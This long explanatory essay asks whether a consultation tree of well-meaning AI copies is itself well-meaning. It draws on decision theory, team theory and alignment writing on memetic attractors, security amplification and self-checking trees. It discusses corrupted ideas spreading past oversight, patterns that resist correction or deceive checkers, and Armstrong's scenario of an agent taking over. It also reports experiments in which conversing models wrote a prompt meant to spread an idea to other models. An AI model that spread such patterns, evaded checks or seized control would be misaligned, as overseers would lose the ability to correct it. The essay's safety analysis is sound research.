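A mismatch is worth nothing, because it either closes the bridge with no detour ready or sends traffic on a detour around an open bridge. If both copies choose A, the plan is worth 10. If both choose B, it is worth only 6, but neither copy can improve it alone, since switching to A would create a mismatch. So each copy can make the best choice given what the other chooses, and together they can still produce the second-best plan.

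The numbers come from Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, where two agents called Whiff and Poof each decide whether to push a button.

### Regan's conclusion about act utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances, which include what other people do. So when both agents choose B, both act rightly. Regan concludes that everyone can follow act utilitarianism successfully without producing the best result.

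Everyone acting rightly doesn't rule out the best result either. If one member could improve a pattern of behavior by acting differently, the pattern was not the best one, so everyone acts rightly in a best pattern. Regan calls act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because the fact that everyone follows it can leave open which pattern they are in. In the tree, the best result requires each copy to do its best for the user, but that doesn't guarantee it.

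Regan agrees that it is in some sense obvious that both copies should choose A, but he denies that this follows from the aim alone. If the other copy is choosing B, then A is the wrong choice. He considers several ways to fill this gap in the argument.

One approach is to treat the other copy as equally likely to choose either option. A is then worth 5 on average and B is worth 3, so both copies choose A. But this result depends on the payoffs. Suppose schedule A with traffic plan B is worth 5 instead of 0. The copy writing the schedule now expects 7.5 from A and 3 from B, while the copy writing the traffic plan expects 5 from A and 5.5 from B. They choose schedule A and traffic plan B, which together are worth 5.

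Another approach is to appeal to symmetry. Two copies of one person in the same position will presumably choose alike, so the only possible results are 10 and 6. This argument is more persuasive for copies than for Whiff and Poof, but it fails if the best plan is for them to choose differently. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both choose A, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Copies who always choose alike get at most 3. If each instead independently chooses A with probability 0.8, they get 3.2 on average, which is the best they can do with a shared random rule.

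Even letting the copies confer would not be enough by itself to coordinate them. Suppose they agree on A. If one is going to break the agreement, the other should break it too, so each does its best for the user, given the other's choice, whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. The agreement helps only if it changes what they expect of each other, or if they are disposed to keep agreements. Similarly, the root could write "assume a full closure" into both questions. This would probably work, because well-meaning copies tend to follow instructions, but that tendency goes beyond sharing the user's aim.

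Regan proves that the problem affects every theory that specifies only which act each agent should do. No such theory can guarantee that the people who follow it, however many there are, achieve the best result they could achieve together. His own theory also prescribes a way of deciding. Each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does its part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it do. Hayward (2023) makes the related point in *Doing Our Best* that moral guidance can't consist only of reacting to the world as one finds it, because other people's moral reasoning partly shapes that world.

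### Parfit on what people do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought Regan's remedy was unnecessary. His draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) keeps act utilitarianism's verdict on each person and adds a verdict on the group. If both choose B, each acts rightly, but the two together act wrongly, because as a pair they had an alternative that neither had alone. Parfit compares this to people who are each weak but together strong.

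Parfit thinks sensible people would seldom get stuck in practice. They have to act on reasonable expectations, and a uniquely best outcome stands out, so each can expect the other to aim for it. But the option that stands out is not always the best one. In his rescue example, two people save lives only if they choose the same one of three options. One option would save nine people and the other two would save ten each. They should choose the option that saves nine, because it is the only one they can both pick out. Parfit also grants that a credible joker could make each person expect the other to choose the worse option. The same would happen in the bridge case if each copy read an old note saying that the other was planning for one lane at a time.

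Four years earlier, *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) had distinguished this kind of failure from a more serious one. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two prisoners each get 10 years if both confess and 2 years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12 years. Whatever the other does, confessing saves a prisoner two years. Two prisoners who successfully pursue their own interests therefore each get 10 years instead of 2.

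A theory that gives everyone the same aim cannot be self-defeating in the way Parfit describes. If people achieve the common aim as well as possible, they are all following the theory.

Copies have different aims if each tries to help its own asker. Suppose two copies with different askers each have a spare hour. Each can polish its own answer, which is worth 1 to its own asker, or collect data for the other asker, which is worth 3 to that asker. Each copy helps its own asker more by polishing, whatever the other does, so both polish and each asker gets 1 when both could have had 3. If the copies were trying to help the user instead, and she benefited equally from both answers, each would collect data for the other asker. A shared aim solves this problem, but not the problem of choosing between A and B.

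### Two kinds of optimum

Parfit pictures choices as a landscape in which better outcomes are higher ground. Two copies who both choose B are on a lower peak, where if either one alone changed its choice, the outcome would be worse. This suggests that the problem would disappear if the landscape had only one peak.

Radner and Marschak (1955), in *Team Decision Problems*, helped to found the branch of mathematics that makes this idea exact. In team theory, the members share one payoff but may have different information. Let ω be the state of the world. Member i observes yᵢ, which depends on ω, and follows a rule γᵢ that turns the observation into an action, uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The team wants its expected payoff to be as high as possible:

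J(γ₁, …, γₙ) = E[v(ω, u₁, …, uₙ)].

There are two ways for a set of rules to be optimal.

- It is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can raise J by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.
- It is *team-optimal* if no other set of rules gives a higher J, even if every member changes at once.

Every team-optimal set of rules is also person-by-person optimal, but the reverse can fail. In Regan's example, B/B is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal.

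### Radner's theorem

In 1962 Radner proved that the reverse does hold for a large class of teams. His theorem covers static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. De Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, and Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, state it in terms of costs. In terms of payoffs, the conditions are roughly these:

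- Each member chooses from a continuous range, such as any number of weeks.
- The payoff is concave in all the actions taken together. This means that a blend of two plans is worth at least as much as the same blend of their values.
- The payoff is differentiable, so it has no sharp corners.
- The expected payoff is finite, and stays finite when the members change their actions slightly.
- Given what a member observes, the expected payoff has zero slope in that member's own action.

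Rules that meet these conditions are team-optimal. If the payoff is strictly concave, no other rules do as well. The condition about slight changes is too restrictive for some applications, according to *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018), and later researchers replaced it with weaker conditions.

The theorem holds because, on a smooth surface, the slope in any joint direction is a sum of the slopes in the members' own directions. If each of those is zero, the joint slope is zero, and a flat point on a concave surface is a global maximum.

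We can turn Regan's example into a case that the theorem's reasoning covers. Let x be the share of the work that the schedule does under full closure, and y the share for which the traffic plan prepares a detour. Suppose the plan is worth

6 + 2(x + y) − 8(x − y)².

This gives 10 when both shares are 1, 6 when both are 0, and 0 when one is 1 and the other 0, as in the table. But B/B is no longer a peak. Starting from x = y = 0, the first copy can raise the value to 6.125 by choosing x = 1/8. The second copy then does best with y = 1/4, the first with x = 3/8, and so on. They can both stop only when both shares are 1. In the original example, they get stuck at B/B because they can't take small steps.

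The condition about corners matters too. Suppose two copies each choose the width of one half of a detour road, up to 10 meters, and the road is worth three times the width of its narrower half minus the total of the two widths. If both halves are 4 meters wide, the road is worth 4. Widening only one half to 5 meters reduces this to 3, so neither copy should widen its half alone, even though the road would be worth 10 if both halves were 10 meters wide.

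When the theorem does apply, copies with different information can achieve the best result without conferring. Suppose the ideal length of the closure is a weeks for the builders and b weeks for traffic. The first copy knows only a and the second knows only b, and the two numbers are independent and average 10 each. The copies choose lengths x and y, and the payoff is −(x − a)² − (y − b)² − (x − y)². The first copy does best by choosing the length halfway between a and the 10 weeks it expects the other to choose on average, so if the builders need 14 weeks, it chooses 12. The second copy does the same with b. By Radner's theorem, no other pair of rules does better on average.

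Most of a tree's work doesn't fit these conditions. Whether to close a bridge is a yes-or-no question, and a written answer is usually a choice among separate alternatives. De Waal and van Schuppen had the same problem with networked computers, each of which must either run a task or pass it on. Without special conditions, even finding the best rules is difficult. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for every problem in a very large class.

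### When one copy's answer is another's information

Radner's theorem also requires that no copy affects what another observes. A tree breaks this condition because an asker learns about its question from other copies' answers. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample that shows how much this matters. It has only two members, a quadratic cost and bell-shaped uncertainty, which would be close to ideal conditions for a static team.

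In the bridge example, a contractor proposes a start date for the closure. The date averages June 1, with a standard deviation of 5 days. The first copy sees the proposal and can move the date, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the number of days moved. The second copy decides when the detour opens, but it sees the final start date only in a summary whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 day. The penalty also includes the square of the gap, in days, between the final start date and the detour's opening.

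In one natural arrangement, the first copy moves the date only about 4 percent of the way toward June 1. The second copy trusts the summary almost completely and opens the detour at 96 percent of the reported distance from June 1. Each rule is the best reply to the other, and the total cost averages 0.96.

But they could do much better. The first copy could move every start date to May 27 or June 6, whichever is closer. The second copy would then open the detour on whichever of those dates is closer to the one in the summary. It would pick the wrong date less than one time in a million, and the total cost would fall to about 0.40, nearly all of it from moving the start date.

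This change helps only if both copies make it. If only the first copy adopts its new rule, the average cost rises to about 1.37, and if only the second does, it rises to roughly 10. The first arrangement is therefore person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, even though both copies can adjust their actions by arbitrarily small amounts. The cost is smooth and has a single lowest point as long as the second copy's information is fixed, but the first copy changes that information when it moves the date. The new date then acts as a signal, which is useful only if the second copy knows how to interpret it.

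The difficulty would disappear if the second copy also saw the contractor's original proposal, because it could then work out the start date exactly. The first copy would never need to move the date, and the cost would be zero. Yüksel and Saldi call information "partially nested" when any member whose observations depend on another member's action also has that other member's information. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* explains that for partially nested teams with linear observations, quadratic costs and bell-shaped uncertainty, person-by-person optimal rules are again team-optimal, because the problem can be converted into a static one. A tree could aim for this by having each copy pass on everything it knew along with its answer, but the purpose of dividing a question is to spare each copy from reading everything.

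### Whether such a tree is trying to help

Regan's and Witsenhausen's examples refute the claim that copies will produce the best result they can together if they share the user's aim and each does its best given what the others do. The original inference has a weaker conclusion, that the tree is trying to help.

We can test the B/B tree by changing how good its plan is. If work on one lane at a time becomes slower, so that B/B is worth 1 instead of 6, neither copy switches, because a mismatch is still worth 0. But if the work would endanger drivers, so that B/B is worth −5, either copy does better by switching to A, even if the other doesn't. The other copy then has reason to follow, which makes the plan worth 10. The tree adapts too little, but it does adapt toward meeting the user's needs, whereas the search that hid the inspection report adapted to keep residents quiet.

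This tree is therefore best described as trying to help and failing. Parfit's verdict fits it well, since he holds that people can together act wrongly without any of them deserving blame. A better inspection report would correct the failure in a tree that had only an old report, but it would not help here, because the copies already know that A/A is better and lack a way to choose it together.

This description is harder to defend for a large tree in which each copy's choice is useful only if hundreds of others match it. A copy might then rarely have reason to switch alone when the user's situation changes. If the tree kept recommending the same plan whatever she needed, there would be little evidence that the tree itself aimed to help her, even though every copy in it did.

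## Patterns that spread through the tree

A tree can acquire an aim that none of its copies started with, because copies pass on some kinds of message more often than others. Suppose the bridge is in good condition. Copies at the bottom of the tree comment on thousands of inspection records, writing 1,000 remarks that a part is sound for every one that a part might be dangerous. Each copy above them summarizes what it reads, passing on 30 percent of the worrying remarks but only 5 percent of the reassuring ones, because there is little to say about a sound bolt.

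Each level then multiplies the ratio of worrying to reassuring remarks by six. Worrying remarks are in the majority after four levels, since 6⁴ = 1,296, and outnumber reassuring ones by about 47 to 1 after six. The root reads mostly warnings and advises closing a sound bridge, although every copy chose sensibly what to mention.

If the root asks for calmer summaries, remarks that begin "this is urgent" may give way to ones that begin "this is probably nothing, but", because readers still pass those on. The wording shifts toward whatever readers will repeat, much as the search for a bridge plan shifted toward whatever kept residents quiet.

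### Where harmful optimization could come from

Christiano named three possible sources of harmful optimization when he answered the commenter who thought that pressure toward misalignment was obvious.

The copies may carry out such optimization deliberately. For example, a tree that designs bridges might search through millions of designs because a competitor that does so gets better ones. The copies may not know how to align the search they chose. If they refuse to search, the tree may be safer but fall behind its competitors.

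Ideas may also compete with each other as they pass from copy to copy, which Christiano calls "memetic" selection. He considers how strong this selection could become in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*. In his 2020 summary of the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah explains that selection among the ideas of 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. Evolution produced creatures with aims of their own, and selection among ideas might do something similar. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano worries that the patterns that spread could become powerful "consequentialists", which would plan toward a goal and resist correction.

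The comparison with evolution may exaggerate the danger. If each copy consults ten others, a tree with 10¹⁰⁰ copies at the bottom has only 100 levels, so an idea that travels straight up it passes through 100 readers. Evolution had far more generations. But selection at each level of the tree acts on an enormous number of variants, and an idea can travel further if copies carry it from the answers they read into the new questions they ask.

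Finally, a person may occasionally start to pursue a harmful goal, either in response to a particular situation or at random, like the urge to watch the world burn that Christiano imagines feeling one day in a million. This can also introduce harmful ideas that selection may then spread. An argument for sabotage that one copy invents is much more dangerous if other copies find it convincing and repeat it.

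The commenter replied that Christiano's whole approach assumes designers can keep adversaries out of the tree's environment, and accused him of never addressing this assumption. Christiano answered that he thinks about these problems a lot and is struggling with them, but believes there are plausible ways to deal with them.

### Patterns that repair themselves

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, describes what might spread in HCH as an attractor, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. He uses it to mean a fairly small set of messages such that a person who receives one will write one from the same set. For example, someone who reads a very sad text might write a very sad text, which makes the next reader sad too. An empty message is also an attractor if the person does nothing unless prompted.

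In a tree, patterns can travel down in the questions or up in the answers. Steiner imagines a copy that responds to a question about malaria vaccines by asking another copy about malaria drugs. The second copy responds by asking about vaccines, and so on forever. A tree has to rule out endless loops like this one to produce any answer. But a sad tone, or a particular way of framing the problem, can pass down through many questions without preventing the tree from finishing.

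The user sees only the answers that come back up the tree. No small set of answers would make a person reply with another from the set regardless of the question, so Steiner loosens the definition for messages travelling up. A set of messages is a "probable attractor" if a reader who receives one will probably respond with another from the set. If each reader continues the pattern with probability 0.9, it lasts about ten levels on average.

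Steiner's main point is that attractors repair themselves. Suppose a pattern of flashing lights could brainwash anyone who saw it into reproducing it. It would make a poor attractor, because one small copying mistake would probably break the spell. A sad text can survive many mistakes. If one copy's version is a little less sad, its reader may still feel sad enough to write something sadder. Steiner therefore expects the most durable attractors to look like ordinary human nature in an exaggerated form. He suggests several candidates:

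- a way of framing the problem, which a reader adopts without considering others;
- a convincing argument for working on something else, or an apparent solution that seems too important not to pass on;
- an emotional tone or a style of writing;
- a joke too funny not to share, or a seductive conspiracy theory.

Steiner opens his discussion with a scene from Harry Potter fan fiction in which Harry tries to find the two prime factors of 181,429 using time travel. He expects a note from his future self with two numbers on it. If they multiply to 181,429, he will send the same numbers back, and otherwise he will send a different pair. The only consistent history should be one in which the note contains 397 and 457. Instead it reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", which frightens Harry so much that he copies it out and sends it back. The note keeps getting sent back because of its effect on the reader,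 even though it doesn't answer his question.

### Attractors and adversarial inputs

Steiner contrasts attractors with adversarial inputs, which are messages designed to make a system fail. He says adversarial inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but may seldom matter unless a powerful adversary is searching for them. Attractors may be easier to remove by changing how the system works, but people reach them through their ordinary reactions, without any adversary. The writer he was addressing agreed, and concluded that adversarial inputs would matter less as long as nobody created an adversary inside HCH.

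This last condition may be hard to meet. If selection among ideas produces a pattern that can plan, the tree will contain an adversary that nobody put there. The pattern could then look for adversarial inputs, and a weakness that had seemed harmless would become dangerous.

### Good attractors

Attractors can also help. Steiner mentions a possible virtuous cycle in which careful answers encourage readers to write careful answers. In the bridge tree, copies that receive answers with clear sources might start to give sources themselves. Christiano also hopes for a good attractor, in which a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible.

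Steiner doubts that one attractor could contain good reasoning on every question. Citing sources helps with a question about trucks, for example, but much less with deciding what the user would regret. He expects long-lasting patterns to reflect human weaknesses at least as much as good reasoning, and so to make answers worse even though nobody intends harm.

Steiner is particularly pessimistic about questions that require philosophical progress. Suppose the root knows it may be stuck in an unproductive way of thinking and asks for every argument that might change its mind. He expects it to receive attractors, because the arguments that reach the root will be those that people find hardest not to repeat. A cautious root would have to limit its search, and might then never escape the views it started with.

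A commenter objected that ordinary human research would face the same danger. If copies of today's researchers would end up with a strange idea, the researchers themselves presumably would too. Steiner agreed that one can think of a person's life in this way, but pointed to some differences. The copies all have the same psychology, so they share the same weaknesses. They also send each other short messages, while a person carries a whole brain state into the next day. And each copy has to produce something that counts as an answer. The commenter thought copies could simply agree to treat unfinished notes as an answer, and suggested using a group of different people so that the copies would be less alike. A mixed group would probably help with jokes or arguments that appeal to only some people, but not with weaknesses that nearly everyone has.

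### How fast a corrupted answer spreads

A simple model shows why small differences in how readers react can have large effects. Each copy consults b others, down through d levels. Each copy at the bottom starts corrupted with probability e. A corrupted answer corrupts its reader with probability q, independently of everything else.

There are bᵈ copies at the bottom, of which ebᵈ start corrupted on average. For the corruption to reach the root from any one of them, it has to corrupt d readers in a row, which happens with probability qᵈ. The expected number of corrupted chains that reach the root is therefore

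ebᵈ × qᵈ = e(bq)ᵈ.

Suppose each copy consults ten others and one in a million starts corrupted.

| q | bq | Expected chains, 10 levels | Expected chains, 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 2 | about 0.001 | about 1 |

In every row, an average of 10¹⁴ copies at the bottom of the 20-level tree start corrupted. If a corrupted answer corrupts its reader 5 percent of the time, the expected number of chains of corruption that reach the root is about one trillionth. At 20 percent, it is about 1. Each level reduces the problem when bq is below 1 and makes it worse when bq is above 1.

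An expected number of 1 does not make corruption certain, because several chains may corrupt the same reader. Let pₙ be the probability that a copy n levels above the bottom is corrupted. Then p₀ = e and

pₙ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − qpₙ)ᵇ.

With q = 0.2, this gives the root a 52 percent chance of being corrupted after 20 levels and an 84 percent chance after 25. Further levels add little. So a tree can be more likely than not to give a corrupted answer even when 999,999 out of every million copies at the bottom start out trustworthy.

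In the model, consulting more copies can also help corruption spread. If a copy asks 20 others instead of ten and is just as likely to fall for each corrupted answer, bq doubles. At q = 0.05, it rises from 0.5 to 1, and the corruption stops dying out.

### What the model leaves out

The copies above the bottom can also start corrupted. If every copy starts corrupted with probability e, the expected number of chains is e(1 + bq + (bq)² + … + (bq)ᵈ). Including the higher copies raises this number only from about 1 to about 2 when q = 0.2. When q = 0.05, it rises from one in a trillion to about two in a million, and half of that comes from the root. So when corruption spreads poorly, the few copies near the top matter most.

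The model also treats all corrupted answers as equally persuasive, which leaves out selection. Suppose nearly all of them have q = 0.05, but one in a million contains an idea with q = 0.5. The average q is still almost exactly 0.05, but over 20 levels, the expected number of chains that reach the root is about 95 for the rare idea and about one trillionth for all the others combined. A corrupted answer that reaches the root therefore almost certainly contains the rare idea. Nobody has to design such an idea, because a large enough tree will probably produce one by accident and then pass it on.

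Identical copies make this worse, because an argument that persuades one copy may persuade every copy in the same position. If q = 0.05 means that one corrupted answer in 20 succeeds at every level and the rest never succeed, about 5 trillion chains could reach the root.

Correction by other copies counters this spread. A reader who sees nine sound answers next to a corrupted one may notice that something is wrong. If readers notice a fraction c of the corruption that would otherwise have succeeded, q falls to q(1 − c). With ten copies and q = 0.2, the corruption dies out if c is greater than 0.5.

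A stricter method is to ask three copies the same question and take the majority answer, as the mathematician John von Neumann proposed for unreliable computer parts. If each answer is independently wrong with probability a, and the part that takes the majority reverses the result with probability f, the result is wrong with probability

(1 − f)(a³ + 3a²(1 − a)) + f((1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)²).

Evans and Schulman (2003) explain in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that comparing three copies' answers can reduce errors only if f, the failure rate of the copy that compares them, is below one in six. Suppose 1 percent of the answers are wrong. If the comparing copy fails one time in a thousand, the result is wrong about 0.13 percent of the time. If it fails one time in five, the result is wrong about 20 percent of the time, and the tree would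 have done better without the comparison. The method also works only if the three copies don't fall for the same idea, and attractors make it likely that they will.

### Making attacks harder

One of Christiano's remedies, which he calls security amplification, aims to combine copies into a group that is harder to corrupt than any one of them. For example, he proposes splitting questions so finely that no copy sees a dangerous message. He has also sketched why the protection might grow from level to level.

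The sketch needs a measure of complexity. Imagine that a well-meaning person picks questions at random using many different strategies. Half of the time, the person picks a random question and then takes one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If question Q turns up with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

A question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. A subquestion is usually simpler than the question it came from, because many other questions also lead to it. "What does a loaded gravel truck weigh?" might come up in deciding whether to close a bridge, widen a road or buy a truck. If each question has 16 subquestions, Christiano's argument requires that someone who sees only a subquestion has at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original, which means the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information.

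Suppose the simplest message that can corrupt a single copy is more complex than the basic questions the tree needs. The group can then split that message into safe pieces, so corrupting the group takes a more complex message. A group made of such groups would be even harder to corrupt. Christiano was sure that his measure of complexity was not quite right, but expected that someone could improve it.

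He also gives the example of a person who fails badly on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire", though nobody knows this. In the tree, separate copies can each handle one word, and others can work with descriptions of the words' meanings, so perhaps no copy ever reads the whole phrase. The copies can also vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation that made the copies produce the phrase themselves, which is much harder than sending it.

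An unreasonably convincing argument is harder to defend against, because some copy eventually has to judge it. Christiano would have the tree examine an abstract description of how it reached its judgment. But an argument might stay convincing when the copies examine their reasons for accepting it, when they examine that examination, and so on, in which case no number of further levels would protect the tree. Christiano calls this a fixed point, and it closely resembles an attractor. He found it hard to construct a plausible example with a false conclusion, and wondered whether an argument that passed every such test would deserve to convince people.

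Christiano later added that splitting questions in this way can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. More importantly for the inference from the copies to the tree, his sketch requires an argument that the group is corrigible as long as every individual in it is, and he treats this as an open question. He thinks the danger from spreading ideas is probably solvable by applying security amplification and reliability amplification to groups as well as individuals, but he finds the subject confusing and says the tools to analyze it are missing. So security amplification might help protect the copies' good intentions, but it can't by itself establish that those intentions pass to the tree.

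### Using the tree to check itself

Christiano's other remedy is to have the tree look for harmful computations within itself. This depends on a property he calls universality. Roughly, a system is universal with respect to a class of programs if we would trust its beliefs over theirs, no matter what we learned about the programs' beliefs. Shah's example is an AI that writes a novel by copying from an obscure book. A person checking the novel might never find the book, but a universal checker would know about the copying because the AI knows about it.

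As the Alignment Newsletter describes the method, a modified tree answers each question as HCH would, but checks the work before returning an answer.

1. The tree records how it reached the answer.
2. A filter, which can itself consult the modified tree, looks for the best argument that something in the record is harmful.
3. It then asks whether, given this argument, the tree should treat the record as harmful.
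4. It repeats the check three times and takes a majority vote.
5. If the vote finds harm, the tree returns a special symbol instead of the answer.

Suppose a computation becomes harmful with probability ε, whatever the question, and checking it takes k times as much compute. Each check then fails with probability about kε. Shah estimates the chance that a harmful computation gets past the vote at roughly k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 100, this is about one in a hundred million, a hundred times lower than ε. If k is 1,000, it is one in a million, the same as ε, so voting doesn't lower the risk. Voting should work better here than on bridge plans, because "is there a problem?" is a yes-or-no question and the copies don't have to agree on one of many good plans.

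The estimate doesn't apply if a particular message makes nearly every copy fail. Christiano hopes that only a small part of the tree would then be harmful, and that a smaller tree unable to support the harmful computation could detect it. Shah wrote that he didn't understand this part of the argument well and would benefit from a concrete example of harmful optimization running on top of copies who see only safe messages.

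The method is most promising against a pattern that plans. If such a pattern has worked out how to deceive the tree, a universal checker would know about the deception too. But a sad tone or a habit of repeating warnings can spread without containing any beliefs about how it spreads. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a similar problem for trained systems. If a system searches for a way to betray its operators, a universal checker might detect its intention. But if training had already done the search and stored only the result, the system might contain no such intention, so the checker would have to examine the training process as well. Selection among ideas can also produce a pattern without a plan. To detect it, a checker would have to compare many messages across levels. In the example of the inspection records, it could count how often copies passed on good and bad news,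 and would quickly find the bias.

### Language models in long exchanges

Language models show some of this behavior when they talk to each other. Anthropic reported that conversations between two Claude models could drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The term "attractor" has since spread, and appears in the title of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

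In early 2026, a researcher in MATS, a training program for AI safety research, let pairs of identical models talk for 30 turns after an open-ended prompt, such as an invitation to discuss anything. Many models settled into a characteristic pattern from several starting prompts. Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented words, while GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. More capable models now exist.

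The GPT-5.2 conversations offer some evidence of self-repair. When the prompt told the models to talk about climbing, they started normally but ended in a loop. When the researcher instead forbade the usual pattern, the models again started normally, but by turn 22 they had produced a branching system for making decisions. When the researcher did both, the models stayed on climbing but discussed it as though they were diagnosing failures in a machine.

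Tests on OLMo, a family of open models, suggest that training can both remove and create attractors. At one stage of training, all five conversations ended with two messages alternating word for word. The conversations were much more varied after a later stage, in which the model learned from preferences between answers. Still later, four out of five ended in brief, meditative remarks. This fits Steiner's expectation that changing a system can remove an attractor, but the change may put another in its place.

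Different models can also develop a pattern together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a color called "synchroil", then wrote a covenant about it and a prompt meant to spread the idea to other models. Sonnet eventually said they were probably in a loop, but Grok carried on. Mixing models therefore doesn't reliably prevent attractors, although one model may notice a pattern that another misses.

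These conversations are good evidence that repeated exchanges can produce patterns nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about a consultation tree. Each model in a conversation sees everything both have written, so an odd remark can influence every later turn. A copy in a tree starts fresh with a short question, which might break the pattern. Most of the conversations also had no task, and none had to produce an answer for a user. One reader of the results pointed out that a pattern can come from small habits without reflecting anything the model prefers. Patterns that adapted to resist correction would be better evidence of an aim, but the researcher did not test for this.

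Other researchers have measured biases that arise in populations of models. To estimate q, an experimenter could plant a known pattern in one answer, give a fresh copy that answer and nine ordinary ones, and count how often the pattern reappears in the copy's own answer. If it reappears less than one time in ten, it should die out as answers pass up the tree.

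## Added premises that make the inference valid

The inference from well-meaning copies to a well-meaning tree needs another premise, the unknown X in Wei Dai's exchange with Christiano. X must be strong enough to ensure that if one level of the tree has good intentions, the next level does too. People must also be able to check X without already knowing what the whole tree is trying to do.

### The argument as an induction

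Let P(n) mean "a tree of depth n is trying to help the user". The repaired argument has two premises.

1. *First level:* P(0). A person who answers alone is trying to help the user.
2. *Added level:* for every n, if P(n), then P(n + 1). When a well-meaning person consults trees of depth n that are trying to help, the larger tree is trying to help too.

If both premises are true, P(n) is true for every n. But the premise about the added level is false for some composition rules. The search that hid the inspection report is a counterexample, because everyone in it meant well.

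Christiano's two options were to strengthen the property that passes from level to level or to change the structure of amplification.

Strengthening the property can make an induction easier, even though it seems to leave more to prove. For example, the sums of the first few odd numbers are all perfect squares: 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. But if we know only that the sum of the first three is a perfect square, we can't show that the next sum is one too. Adding 7 to 9 gives 16, which is a perfect square, but adding 7 to 25 gives 32, which isn't. The stronger claim that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is easy to prove, because the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

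Similarly, the next level may need to know more about a copy than that it is trying to help. If the root knows only that copy A means well, it can't tell whether A's page about the bridge is balanced. If it also knows that A labels every one-sided text, it can read the page correctly.

The other option is to keep the property and change how a level combines its parts. For example, the root of the bridge search could ask for a few sensible plans instead of the one with the lowest total.

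Christiano himself proposes corrigibility as a stronger property. He first hoped to show that amplification keeps agents "benign", meaning that they act according to people's preferences. In *Corrigibility* he writes that he should have argued for corrigibility instead.

### Five candidate premises

Each way for a tree to go wrong suggests a premise that would rule it out.

| Premise | What it requires | What it rules out |
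|---|---|---|
| One user | Every copy is trying to help the user, not just its asker. | Copies polish their own answers when they could do more for her by helping each other. |
| Visible purpose | For each consequential step, some copy understands what it is for and can stop it. | Honest people carry out a fraud by doing sums. |
| Selection for helpfulness only | When the tree keeps some plans or messages and drops others, it keeps the more helpful ones. | A search favors plans that keep residents quiet. |
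| Reliable range | Copies receive only questions on which they reliably keep trying to help. | A clever message turns a copy against the user. |
| Consistent answers | Some copy compares linked answers and resolves contradictions in the user's favor. | The tree reports that the bridge is unsafe and traffic could cope, but advises keeping it open. |

A step is consequential if a different result would change the advice. Adding 10 and 5 was consequential in the bridge search because it made the plan with the hidden report win. The copy that did the sum could not see this, so the premise requires another copy that could see it.

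The reliable range matters even if nobody's aims change. In *ALBA*, a response to an early version of Christiano's proposal, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a measure of human happiness that is accurate in ordinary circumstances. Each agent passes it on perfectly to a more powerful successor. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over and push the world into extraordinary circumstances, where the measure no longer tracks what is good for people. The agent before it would agree with everything it does, because they have the same objective. Armstrong attributes the failure to the increase in capacity.

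The premise about the added level has to cover the new questions that a deeper tree will receive. A tree that reliably helps a town with its bridge might not help if the town asks it to redesign the local economy.

### Whether the premises suffice

Suppose a tree meets all five premises but has an aim other than helping. Its advice then keeps adapting to suit that aim, and something in the tree must cause this. No copy has the aim, since every copy is trying to help the user. No process selects for it either, since the tree selects only for helpfulness. So if copies and selection are the only possible sources of an aim, the tree has no aim other than helping. The requirement to select only for helpfulness also excludes the tree that always asked for the strongest case for whatever the user proposed, because that tree selected evidence according to which side it supported.

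The tree might still have no aim at all. Suppose the root receives a thousand careful answers about the bridge, cannot read them in a day, and always advises closing it to be safe. Every copy means well, nothing selects for a harmful result, and the answers may be consistent. But the root gives the same advice whether the bridge has deep cracks or none, so the tree fails the test for trying to help.

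A sixth premise would exclude this case by requiring that important changes in the user's situation reach a copy that can respond, and that the response reach the root in a usable form. The argument is then fairly strong. When the inspection finds cracks, some copy learns of them and wants to tell its asker, the information reaches the root, and the root wants to act on it. This is still not a proof, because "understands", "consequential" and "helpful" have no exact definitions. Christiano calls his own version of the argument "not at all formal".

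Adding the premise that any tree of well-meaning copies is well-meaning would make the inference valid, but only by assuming what it was meant to show. Radner's theorem is not circular in this way, because one can check that a payoff is concave without knowing whether the team's rules are optimal.

The premise about selection comes close to the trivial repair if it means that nothing about the tree as a whole favors anything except helpfulness, because it then almost states the conclusion. If it means only that each copy chooses sensibly what to keep, people can check it one copy at a time, but it is too weak to make the inference valid. The copies that passed on remarks about inspection records each chose sensibly, but the root still read mostly warnings about a bridge that was sound.

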